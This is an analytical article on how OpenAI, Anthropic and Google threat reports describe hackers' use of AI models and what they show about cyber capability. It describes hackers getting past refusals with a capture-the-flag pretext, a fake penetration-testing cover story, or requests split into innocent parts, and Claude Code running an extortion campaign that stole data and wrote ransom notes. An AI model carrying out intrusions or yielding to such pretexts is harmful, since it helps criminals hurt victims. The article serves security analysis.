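# AI developers' threat intelligence reports as evidence of offensive cyber capability

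## What a developer's threat report is and what it can see

A threat report is a company's published account of how hackers, fraudsters or propagandists have used AI. Most come from three developers, or companies that build and offer AI models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The reports are about threat actors, a security term for any person or group that carries out or prepares malicious activity, whether for a state, for money or for a cause. The first was OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (February 2024), on five hacking groups that the company linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Google and Anthropic followed in early 2025.

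Outsiders read these reports for news about hackers and as evidence of what AI models can do in a cyberattack. The quality of that evidence depends on how developers produce the reports and how much of an attack they can observe.

### From a suspicious account to a published case

Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that its staff detect concerning activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards and share what they learned. OpenAI and Google describe much the same process.

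Detecting hackers is hard because most of what they type into a chatbot looks like what anyone else types. *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (Axios, 2024) calls this the biggest challenge for companies trying to find new threats on their own systems. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a hacker whom Google linked to China. The hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer that the hacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The hacker then claimed to be playing capture the flag, a competition in which players attack practice systems, and Gemini helped. Google's analysts noted that the same questions from a real player would have been harmless.

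A filter that looks only at single questions will miss some hackers and flag some students. Anthropic described a broader set of tools in March 2025. Classifiers screen what users ask and what Claude answers. A tool called Clio, which Axios likened to Google's tracking of search trends, shows staff what people use Claude for. Hierarchical summarization condenses individual conversations and then condenses the summaries, so investigators can cover far more text than they could read.

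Other cases begin with a tip. Microsoft supplied information for OpenAI's first report. In 2026 a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a fraud ring in Cambodia, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

Investigators then go through the account's logs, which contain the stored prompts, the model's answers and whatever the user pasted in. Users sometimes reveal a lot this way. An Iranian state group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the script's encryption key and the address of the server the group used to control infected machines. Google used what it learned to disrupt the wider campaign. OpenAI's investigators also use the company's models to follow leads and assess what a user is trying to do. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) combined review by analysts with analysis by a language model, and covered only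 the Gemini web app.

The investigators place the activity on the attack lifecycle, the sequence of stages in an intrusion (Anthropic also writes "kill chain"). Hackers first study the target (reconnaissance), then gain a foothold, often with a stolen password or a deceptive email. From there they move to other machines in the network, collect what they came for and copy it out. Google's analysts also tag what they find with codes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. In November 2025 they mapped the lifecycle for a suspected Chinese hacker who had consulted Gemini at most stages, from reconnaissance to data theft. Such maps need careful reading, because a model that answers a hacker's questions at every stage is doing much less than one that carries out every stage itself.

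The distinction matters more now that hackers use agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, uses tools and takes actions with little human input. Its scaffolding is the software around it that supplies tools and memory and chains its tasks together. The scaffolding has to send the results of each command back to the model before the model can choose the next one, so the developer's log comes much closer to a record of the intrusion. The log still covers only the attacker's side. It may include the model's mistaken claims of success, and it usually leaves out what the hackers did by hand or with other tools.

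A developer often has only the users' word for anything that happened outside the log. OpenAI estimated from the Cambodian fraudsters' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of targets. The messages also mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, which OpenAI wrote that it could not verify.

Next comes attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, usually with a stated level of confidence. OpenAI judged that the fraud ring "very likely" originated in Cambodia and was "likely" operating in or around the city of Poipet, so it was more confident about the country than the city. Anthropic gives each threat actor it catches misusing AI a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. In its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that ties the operation to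 Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group, which is a weaker claim than an independent finding that the two are the same. Anthropic's analysts also wrote that technical sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals work at a level that used to take a state's resources. If they are right, attribution will get harder as models improve.

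The developer then bans the accounts, but this does not always get rid of the user. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group, which Google links to China, that tried out a script to automatically register premium accounts with AI services and immediately cancel them.

Much of the sharing happens in private, with governments, other companies and security firms. The most useful things to share are indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address that the attackers used or the signature of a malicious file. A hospital or bank that receives a list of them can search its own records for signs of the same attackers. Developers don't always publish these indicators. Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign, which the company said AI had carried out almost by itself, included none. The security blog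 mbgsec (2025) reposted the text and complained that, without indicators, code or network captures, nobody else could investigate independently. Anthropic did publish indicators for GTG-20006 in 2026.

The last step is choosing what to publish, and the developers are open about being selective. OpenAI promised in 2024 to inform the public "when warranted". Anthropic (2025) said of its August report that its team looks for sophisticated cases, and in September 2026 it wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. The reports therefore can't show how often misuse occurs, and ten intrusions in one report after three in the previous one is not evidence of a threefold rise.

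The subject matter also changes from report to report. The contents page of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists mostly scams and covert influence operations, but this doesn't mean that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

### What each publisher can observe

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly see the use of their own models. They see that use very clearly, since they hold the exchanges between the hacker and the model. For everything else, they depend on partners, public reporting and what users happen to mention.

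Hackers may use models from more than one company. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that some of its banned users appeared to have used, or tried to use, another American company's models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI said more generally in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. A developer that sees a hacker use its model only for routine tasks may therefore be missing more advanced work done elsewhere.

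Some hackers also hide by pooling accounts. Google's May 2026 report lists tools that put many accounts, across Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's services, behind a single access point. These tools can make a dozen users look like one, or one look like a dozen, which obscures the patterns that monitoring relies on. When a hacker downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine, no developer has a log. mbgsec asked why Chinese state hackers would run a secret operation through an American company's service when they had plenty of Chinese models to choose from. Whatever the answer in that case, hackers who avoid American services for secrecy will rarely appear in American developers' reports.

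Google's GTIG draws on its own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which victims call in after a break-in, as well as on misuse of Gemini. Its analysts take apart malware that they recover and follow advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums. In the essay *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, its vice-president, Sandra Joyce, claims that Google has a unique view of both AI misuse and the wider threat landscape. The claim has some support, because Google's researchers have found evidence that a developer would not find in its own chat logs. In November 2026, according to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, they found an AI-driven hacking system on a server that its operator had left exposed, along with data stolen from victims.

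Google has a wider view, but it often cannot see the attackers' conversations with an AI model, so its analysts must infer the role of AI from what the attackers left behind. In May 2026 they did this with an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker when attackers find or exploit it. Judging from the look of the code, they had high confidence that an AI model had helped, and they did not believe the model was Gemini. If Anthropic or OpenAI had a record of the hacker's session, they would not need to guess whether their model had taken part, though they might know far less about what the exploit was later used to do. Even in the case of the exposed server, Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

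### The main reports, February 2024 to November 2026

- 14 February 2024: OpenAI, with Microsoft
- October 2024: OpenAI, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI*
- January 2025: Google, on Gemini
- 21 February 2025: OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*
- March 2025: Anthropic, its first
- 5 June 2025: OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*
- August 2025: Anthropic
- October 2025: OpenAI
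- 5 November 2025: Google
- November 2025: Anthropic, on the Chinese espionage campaign
- 12 February 2026: Google, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*
- 25 February 2026: OpenAI
- 11 May 2026: Google
- June 2026: Anthropic, on its first year of threat intelligence
- 8 September 2026: Google, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*
- September 2026: Anthropic
- 16 November 2026: Google, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*

OpenAI also published narrower reports in 2026, including the one on the Cambodian fraud ring and, in October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers propaganda.

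### Three questions that the reports run together

A threat report is best suited to showing what attackers did with the model, at least for the attackers the developer caught.

Security researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools available without it. Anthropic defines it as the extra harm with AI compared to without, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. At the low end is productivity help, where AI speeds up tasks the attacker could already do but adds no new abilities. A log records only the attack with AI. Nobody watched the same hackers attempt the same break-ins without Claude, so even a careful statement about uplift in a threat report is an analyst's estimate of how they would have done without it.

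Developers test what a model could do when used by experts with good scaffolding, many attempts and no safeguards in the way. In these tests, experts or agents attack practice systems. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards under the company's safety framework. By 2026 OpenAI was publishing this kind of statement separately from its misuse reports. Its *Security* index has an entry dated 1 September for "Path to Astra", on critical capabilities and safeguards.

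OpenAI's first report distinguished less clearly between what malicious groups had done with its models and what the models could do. According to its subtitle, the company's findings showed that its models "offer only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". But the findings concerned five groups that had mostly looked up public information, translated documents and fixed code. A request for a translation does not show whether the model could have written an exploit. Further down, the report gave much better evidence for the claim: OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with outside security experts, who found that it added little to what public tools without AI could already do. The claim rests on those tests, since the five groups' activity was consistent with it but would have been just as consistent with a far more dangerous model whose abilities nobody had yet fully used.

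Suppose that a developer releases a model that could break into 60 out of 100 practice networks if experts ran it with good scaffolding and no safeguards, but nobody has run that test. In the first year, the developer catches a spy agency that used the model to translate documents and a fraudster who used it to polish emails. It publishes both cases accurately, and readers conclude that the model is good for language and not much else. In the second year, it catches a gang that connected the same model to scanning tools and had it break into five small companies. Readers now know that the model can break into at least those five. The model has not changed, and readers still don't know how many of the 100 practice networks it could break into.

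Observed misuse can therefore set a lower bound on a model's capability, given sound evidence that the break-ins happened and that the model, rather than the gang, did the work. It does not set a lower bound on uplift. If the gang could have entered the same five companies with a free scanner, the model perhaps saved it only a few afternoons of work.

Threat reports can't set an upper limit on a model's capability in the same way. The attackers may never have asked for the hard tasks, or may have lacked the skill to set them up. Safeguards may have blocked the requests. Better hackers may have escaped detection, or used another model for the difficult part. If enough skilled and motivated hackers really tried for long enough and failed, that would be some evidence that the model is weak, but a selection of notable cases doesn't show how many attempts failed.

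All the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger lines, Fable and Mythos, and noted that safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do in this area. The cases therefore give a lower bound on what the weaker models can do, but readers need capability tests to estimate what the stronger ones could do for a capable attacker.

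## Surveys of banned accounts that found only productivity help

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI published five reports that covered hackers, and each time it concluded that they had saved some work by using ChatGPT but learned nothing new from it. Google reached much the same conclusion about Gemini in January 2025. These findings strongly influenced the early view that AI mattered little in cyberattacks.

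### The disclosure of February 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft published on the same day. OpenAI's post was short, and most of the detail is in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups, and already knew some of the servers and other infrastructure they used. It collected data on activity from that infrastructure and shared it with OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its own services. Because the search started from known hackers, it would not have found a group that Microsoft had never noticed.

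The companies profiled five groups. Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly because of the war in Ukraine, and wanted help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that had posed as universities and charities to draw out experts on North Korea, asked for the names of such experts, drafts of phishing messages, and information about publicly known software flaws. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had the models write phishing emails, including one that pretended to come from an international development agency and another that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The group also asked for code and for ways to avoid detection on a machine it had broken into.

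The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, debugged code, asked for translations and looked for commands that are useful after a break-in. Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of targeting American defence contractors, spent 2023 using the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people and regional politics. OpenAI reported that the group also translated technical papers and looked up common ways to hide a running program. When Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined.

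Microsoft concluded that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". It wrote that neither it nor OpenAI had yet observed "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques", and that their research had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. These statements describe what the two companies had seen, whereas OpenAI's phrase "only limited, incremental capabilities" described the models and was based on its earlier tests of GPT-4. Neither company reported how many accounts or requests it had found, or which models the five groups had used.

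Microsoft also proposed adding nine categories of AI use by hackers to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and OpenAI sorted hackers' requests into these categories in its later reports. The categories are convenient but coarse. "LLM-assisted vulnerability research" (an LLM is a large language model) covers asking about a flaw that has been publicly known for two years, and it would also cover discovering a new one, so the label doesn't show how much help the hacker got.

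### Nine more cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's next four reports on the subject contain nine case studies of hackers, though most of their pages cover propagandists and fraudulent job applicants. *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) contains the first three hacker case studies, all of which began with an outside tip.

In May 2024 a security team warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a group probably based in China, was sending emails with malware to OpenAI staff. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed support. OpenAI investigated the infrastructure behind the campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used it too. The group had used those accounts to ask about known software flaws, how to attack the infrastructure of a prominent car manufacturer, and which topics would interest government employees.

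The CyberAv3ngers, whom public reports tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attack industrial control equipment. OpenAI said their recent targets included a water authority in Pennsylvania and water services in Ireland, which were disrupted for two days. The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices and for lists of electricity companies in Jordan. OpenAI said much of this was information that an attacker would once have found with a search engine.

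Another Iranian actor, STORM-0817, pasted in code for unfinished Android spyware and asked for help with the errors. OpenAI called the spyware "relatively rudimentary". STORM-0817 was also building a tool to collect the details of Instagram followers, and appeared to be testing it on an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government.

After reviewing these cases, OpenAI wrote that it had not seen evidence of attackers making "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to create substantially new malware". It called this consistent with its assessment of GPT-4o, its main model at the time, under its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In that assessment, OpenAI had not found that GPT-4o materially advanced anyone's ability to exploit real-world vulnerabilities. Here too, the assessment was better evidence about the model than the cases were.

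In February 2025 a tip from an industry partner led OpenAI to accounts with possible links to North Korea. Some behaved like Emerald Sleet, a group whose accounts OpenAI had closed a year before. The users wanted help with publicly available remote-access tools and with phishing cryptocurrency investors. While debugging, one user revealed the addresses of malicious files that security vendors did not seem to know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several vendors can now detect the files. OpenAI wrote that the model's answers "either did not offer any novel capability or were refusals".

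OpenAI's two hacking entries from June 2025 show attackers adapting. A Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, and abandoned it. OpenAI named the operation ScopeCreep because the developer hid the malware in a fake copy of a tool that draws crosshairs in video games. OpenAI's detection systems found the accounts anyway, and the company worked with the code hosting provider to take the malware down. OpenAI described the malware's capabilities as "not particularly novel".

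The other entry covers accounts linked to two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Their users mostly asked for help with scripts and system administration, or for public information about American military technology. One user had a more ambitious idea and was researching how to give a language model the results of a network scan, have it write the next command, return the output to it and repeat, which is the basic loop of an agent. OpenAI said that the investigation had given it unusually broad visibility, and it again found no evidence of abilities that the groups "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources".

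By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds since it began publishing threat reports. The three new hacking cases fitted the pattern. A Russian-speaking developer was working on malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for components that could each have an innocent use, then probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of the requests took deep knowledge of Windows, so the developer was not a beginner. A set of Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had attributed to North Korean hackers, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign.

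The last case involved Chinese-speaking operators who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. They used ChatGPT to write polite emails in several languages but forgot to remove giveaways such as implausible contact details in the signatures. Although they discussed the finer points of encryption with the model, they protected their malware's traffic with a simple fixed key. OpenAI judged that they wanted "linguistic fluency, localization, and persistence" from the model, meaning fewer language mistakes, quicker routine code and faster fixes when something broke. OpenAI wrote in the report's opening summary that it had found "no evidence of new tactics".

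OpenAI's 2026 reports are mostly about scams and propaganda, so its published evidence on what hackers gain from its models still comes mostly from 2024 and 2025. The scam cases in the February report have little bearing on intrusions. In those cases, OpenAI found the kind of help it had found before, with fraudsters using ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign.

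### Google's survey of Gemini users

For its January 2025 study, Google started from the government-backed groups it already tracked and matched their technical traces with activity on Gemini. It found users from more than 20 countries and counted more than 20 Chinese groups, more than ten Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian. The survey was much wider than anything OpenAI had published, but it offers less detail about each group.

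Iranian hackers used Gemini the most. More than 30% of their use came from one group, APT42 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for government-backed hackers), which researched defence experts and had Gemini write and translate material for phishing. Chinese groups often used Gemini to get further into a network they had already broken into. Google compared them to an IT administrator trying to streamline and automate routine work, and they asked questions that an administrator might ask, such as how to install a plug-in on every computer in an organisation or how to find out which machines the administrators use.

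North Korean groups asked Gemini for help with malware. They also asked for cover letters and average salaries, probably for the scheme in which North Koreans take remote jobs at Western companies under false names. One group asked repeatedly for code to record from a webcam and got several versions, and the repetition made Google suspect that the group was frustrated with the answers. Russian groups barely used Gemini, and most of their use looked benign.

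Hackers who ran into Gemini's safeguards made little effort to get around them. Google saw them rephrase a request, send it again, or paste in a jailbreak they had found online (text designed to make a model ignore its safety training). These attempts failed. One group gave up on the session after Gemini refused to write code to knock websites offline.

Google concluded that AI "is not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It saw hackers use AI for common tasks, but did "not see indications of them developing novel capabilities". It compared AI's usefulness to skilled hackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two widely used toolkits for breaking into systems, and said AI helped less skilled hackers learn and build tools faster. The comparison is less reassuring than it may sound, because those toolkits made existing kinds of attack available to many more people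 without introducing new ones.

In its next report, in November 2025, Google (2025) wrote that attackers were "no longer leveraging artificial intelligence (AI) just for productivity gains", citing malware that uses AI while it runs. Yet its update of 12 February 2026, which covers the last quarter of 2025, again described "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. Google had still not seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It had found more malware that requests code from Gemini, but considered it experimental. Criminals, too, had yet to make breakthroughs in building AI tools.

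Much of the February update is unrelated to intrusions. It opens with attempts to copy Gemini by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts. Google attributed these attempts to companies and researchers around the world rather than to state hackers.

The section on hackers did, however, trace what happened after a few of the chats, which analysts could rarely do in the earlier surveys. An unidentified actor used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group had Gemini compile information on individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and soon added similar people in Pakistan to its targets. This link is looser, because Google had not seen the group directly target anyone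 as a result of the research. Both cases are evidence that hackers use what the model gives them, but they are weak evidence of uplift, because a patient person with a search engine can also find email addresses.

There were also early signs of automation. The Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher testing an automated hacking tool, and had Gemini analyse weaknesses and draw up test plans against particular American targets. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week and tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. Google also mentioned a product that advertised autonomous agents, and wrote that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". Google may have meant only that product. If it meant agents in general, the remark could only apply to its own observations, because three months earlier Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign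 run largely by an agent.

### From "we saw none" to "there is none"

Fortune (2025) summed up the January study by reporting that hackers "have not been able to use Gemini to generate novel attack methods". Google had written only that it did not see indications of new capabilities. Fortune's claim requires much more evidence. To support it, Google would have had to see a fair sample of the hackers who use Gemini, and those hackers would have had to seriously try something new, with good tools and without Gemini refusing to help.

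The groups Google counted in the four main countries total at least 44. Suppose that Gemini gave a real new ability to one in 20 of the hacking groups that used it, and that Google's 44 were a random sample of those groups. The chance that none of the 44 had gained such an ability would be about 10%, so finding none would be decent evidence that the true rate is below one in 20. But if the groups that gain the most are also the most careful, and Google notices them only a fifth as often as the others, the chance of finding none rises to about 63%, and the same result is hardly evidence of a lower rate.

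The real samples were not random. Microsoft and Google started from hackers they already tracked, and at least four of OpenAI's nine later cases began with a tip. SweetSpecter was discovered because it carelessly attacked OpenAI's own employees from the same infrastructure it used for ChatGPT. The ScopeCreep developer was more careful, and OpenAI still caught them, but nobody knows how many other hackers took better precautions and escaped detection.

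OpenAI conceded in 2024 that it could not stop every instance of misuse. Google discussed the problem most openly when it tried to explain why it saw so few Russians. It suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian products, running models on their own machines or favouring another Western company's model. The same explanations could apply to the best hackers of any country. Neither company estimated what share of users it had missed.

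The surveys also looked mostly at chat. Google's January 2025 study left out the API, which lets software call a model directly. In a chat window the hacker has to copy each command out and paste each result back in, which is slow and limits what a model can contribute to an intrusion. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that, in the Russian-speaking developer's case, its models "were not used to execute any threat actor tooling". Evidence from chat use can't rule out that the same model would be much more dangerous inside an agent. Google allowed for this possibility, writing that current models "on their own" were unlikely to enable breakthroughs and that new agentic systems were emerging daily. OpenAI reported the Chinese user's plan for an automated loop but did not discuss what the plan meant for the finding.

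Salmon Typhoon's requests date from 2023, and findings about GPT-4 or GPT-4o don't show what later, better models can do. OpenAI called its October 2024 report "a snapshot", and a year later it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards as its models' capabilities advanced. By 2026, there was less justification for still quoting "limited, incremental".

Surveys will also find less uplift among hackers who have other options. A Chinese state group that already writes its own malware will gain little from a chatbot that can write simple malware, while a beginner might gain a lot. OpenAI wrote that hackers could have got the same help from public resources, but it did not ask whether a particular person could have found, understood and combined those resources in the time available. The comparison is probably fair for Salmon Typhoon but may not be for a beginner. The surveys contain few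 beginners, since investigators mostly looked for known state groups.

Malicious users can also turn to other AI models. The Chinese-speaking phishers of October 2025 asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and users in the Panda cluster wanted to run DeepSeek on their own machines. OpenAI said it could not confirm whether the phishers had gone ahead or which model they had used. But according to Google, criminals struggle to build their own models and fall back on established ones. One underground service advertised as running its own private AI relied on commercial products, including Gemini. So developers probably see a large share of criminal use, even if they see less of what the most secretive state groups do.

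Refusals may be the biggest complication. Google found that Gemini helped with common tasks, while "more elaborate or explicitly malicious tasks" set off its safeguards. The model was therefore least likely to answer the requests that would have revealed the most about its limits. If it refuses a hacker's request for working attack code, the log contains no evidence of whether the code would have been any good. OpenAI reported that the answers to the North Korean users were either nothing new or refusals. These are very different results, and OpenAI did not say how many there were of each.

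The distinction hardly matters to a bank worried about ordinary ChatGPT users, since a model that refuses does no harm. But it matters a great deal to anyone asking what hackers could do if they got past the safeguards or obtained a similar model without any. The reports often mention refusals, usually as good news about safety, but not as a reason to be less sure about capability.

None of this makes the early findings wrong. Several state groups with money, skill and a motive had access to these chatbots, and the analysts who read their requests found questions about system administration and translation work. The operators who left fake-looking contact details in their phishing emails had clearly not become experts. This supports the narrower claim that chatting with the models of 2023 to 2025 did not give the known groups any obvious new capabilities, which agrees with OpenAI's tests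 of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Even the narrower claim depends on the word "novel". A gang that sends convincing phishing emails in six languages instead of one, or repairs its malware in an hour instead of a week, has gained uplift by Anthropic's definition, which includes speed and scale, but an analyst looking for new techniques in its requests will find none. Google acknowledged that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume", but neither Google nor OpenAI gave a figure for how much faster.

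## The data extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025

In most of the cases that OpenAI and Google described, hackers asked a chatbot questions and then did the hacking themselves. Anthropic's first threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025), was similar. In one of its two cases about hacking tools, a skilled developer had Claude rewrite software that collected leaked passwords for security cameras. In the other, a novice used Claude to turn a crude malware generator into one that had a graphical interface and was much better at avoiding security software. Anthropic thought that AI could "flatten the learning curve" for people like the novice, but it had not confirmed that either person's tools worked against real targets.

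The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is about a criminal who had Claude run commands inside other organisations' networks, steal their data and write the ransom notes. Anthropic tracks this criminal as GTG-2002.

Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", a term it credited to security researchers and used to mean having a coding agent carry out operations on victims' networks. The security company Malwarebytes, in *Claude AI chatbot abused to launch “cybercrime spree”* (2025), explained the term by comparison with "vibe coding", in which someone describes the program they want and an AI writes it. Anthropic's definition concerns only who runs the commands. Anthropic considered GTG-2002 a sophisticated criminal, although the similarity to "vibe coding" suggests an amateur.

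### From the first scan to the ransom note

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and can run commands as well as suggest them. The criminal ran it on an operating system made for security testing and gave it a file of instructions that applied to every exchange. The file included a cover story that the user was testing companies' security under official contracts, along with the criminal's preferred attack methods and rules for choosing targets.

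Anthropic divides the operation into five phases:

1. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways through which staff log in to a company's network from outside) and listed vulnerable ones by country and technology.
2. Inside a network, it looked for the most important servers, collected passwords and advised the criminal on how to gain more control and reach other machines.
3. It wrote malware, and when security software caught the first versions, it suggested ways to disguise them.
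4. It copied out data and sorted it. The victims included a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, and the stolen files contained social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by American arms export rules.
5. It helped with the extortion.

GTG-2002 stole its victims' files and threatened to publish them, instead of encrypting them and charging for the key as ransomware gangs traditionally do. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote each victim a note that included its finances and number of employees, with threats based on the regulations in its industry. The notes appeared on victims' machines at start-up, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay before the penalties started to rise. Claude also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it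 to other criminals or blackmailing the people named in it.

The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin according to one passage of the report, and occasionally exceeded $500,000 according to another. Gizmodo reported that the operation had lasted more than three months and that it was unclear how many victims had paid. It also reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, believed one hacker outside the United States was responsible.

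Anthropic put the number of organisations at 17 or more in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare and emergency services, and religious institutions. In its full report, it described the operation as "potentially affecting" these organisations, while in its shorter announcement it said the criminal had targeted them. OODA Loop, a technology news site, called them "the hacked parties". For Reuters, Sriram (2025) reported in *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* that Anthropic's internal systems had stopped the attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a month of data theft and ransom notes. Anthropic did ban the accounts, but only after the criminal had used them for extortion. Its staff found the operation through ad hoc searching, and the company built a classifier for this kind of activity only afterwards.

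### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Klein went further in an interview with The Verge, quoted by OODA Loop, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Less than three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gave a different impression of the extortion campaign, stating that "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". That report was about GTG-1002, a Chinese group whose campaign Anthropic judged to be 80 to 90 percent automated.

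The two accounts can both be true, because an agent can do the work at every stage while a person tells it when to start and what to go after next. But the August interview would probably lead readers to imagine a much more independent machine than the November report would. In August, Anthropic did not estimate how the work was divided, and its descriptions of the phases sometimes have Claude acting and sometimes have it giving "guidance" or "assistance" to someone else.

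It's also unclear who first got into the networks. The November report says the criminal began the intrusions with already compromised VPNs. The August report describes the scan for vulnerable VPNs, but its section on "initial access" is mostly about what Claude did once it was inside. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a session summary, one of the criminal's requests is to break into companies "using supplied access details". If the criminal often supplied the login, the case is good evidence that Claude could find its way around a company's network in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that it could break into one.

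Anthropic claimed that AI increased the speed and scale of the attacks, writing that one operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. It did not claim that GTG-2002 lacked skill, and the instruction file suggests some skill, since a beginner would not have known which methods to put in it. The claim about scale is plausible, because a person working alone would struggle to read the files of 17 organisations and write each a personal threat within a month. But Anthropic did not compare the campaign with extortion done without AI, and if some of the 17 were only targets, the pace was slower than that figure implies.

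### Ransomware from someone who could not write it

Anthropic's second main cyber case concerns an actor who lacked technical skill. GTG-5004, whom Anthropic places in the United Kingdom, had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a version with a web console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding malicious programs from security software cost $1,200. The seller advertised these products as being for educational and research use only.

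Anthropic's analysts examined the ransomware and called it capable. It encrypted files, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps and used several methods to avoid monitoring software. The analysts wrote that the seller "does not appear capable" of writing the encryption or the evasion methods without Claude. In the announcement, Anthropic dropped the qualification and wrote that without Claude the seller "could not implement or troubleshoot core malware components".

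It is hard to tell from a log that the seller could not program, because a person who asks Claude to write everything may be a competent programmer saving time, and the finished code looks the same either way. Questions that no competent person would need to ask would be better evidence. Anthropic published simulated versions of such questions for another case in the report, on North Korea's remote-job scheme. One user asks how to check whether a programming language is installed, and another asks what an emoticon means. Anthropic published nothing comparable for the ransomware seller. It described malware that became more advanced as the seller kept steering Claude, which suggests that the seller at least knew what to ask for.

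Interviews with two researchers at the security firm Expel provide some evidence against the claim. Drawing on them, Scholes (2026) concluded in *AI malware* that good malware still takes expertise and that "low-skill attackers using AI get low-quality results". This doesn't refute Anthropic, which had read the code in question. But Anthropic reported adverts and prices for the ransomware without naming a buyer or a victim, so readers can't tell how well it worked in use.

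The report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer under the heading "No-code malware development campaign", which is a strange label because the same page says the developer had strong knowledge of Windows internals. The developer relied on Claude to write the code, so Claude probably helped mostly by making the work faster. One useful piece of outside evidence is that samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public website that scans uploaded files for malware, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Anthropic took this as a sign of "potential active deployment", but the developer could also have uploaded some of the samples to check whether antivirus programs would detect them.

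### Nine months in Vietnam

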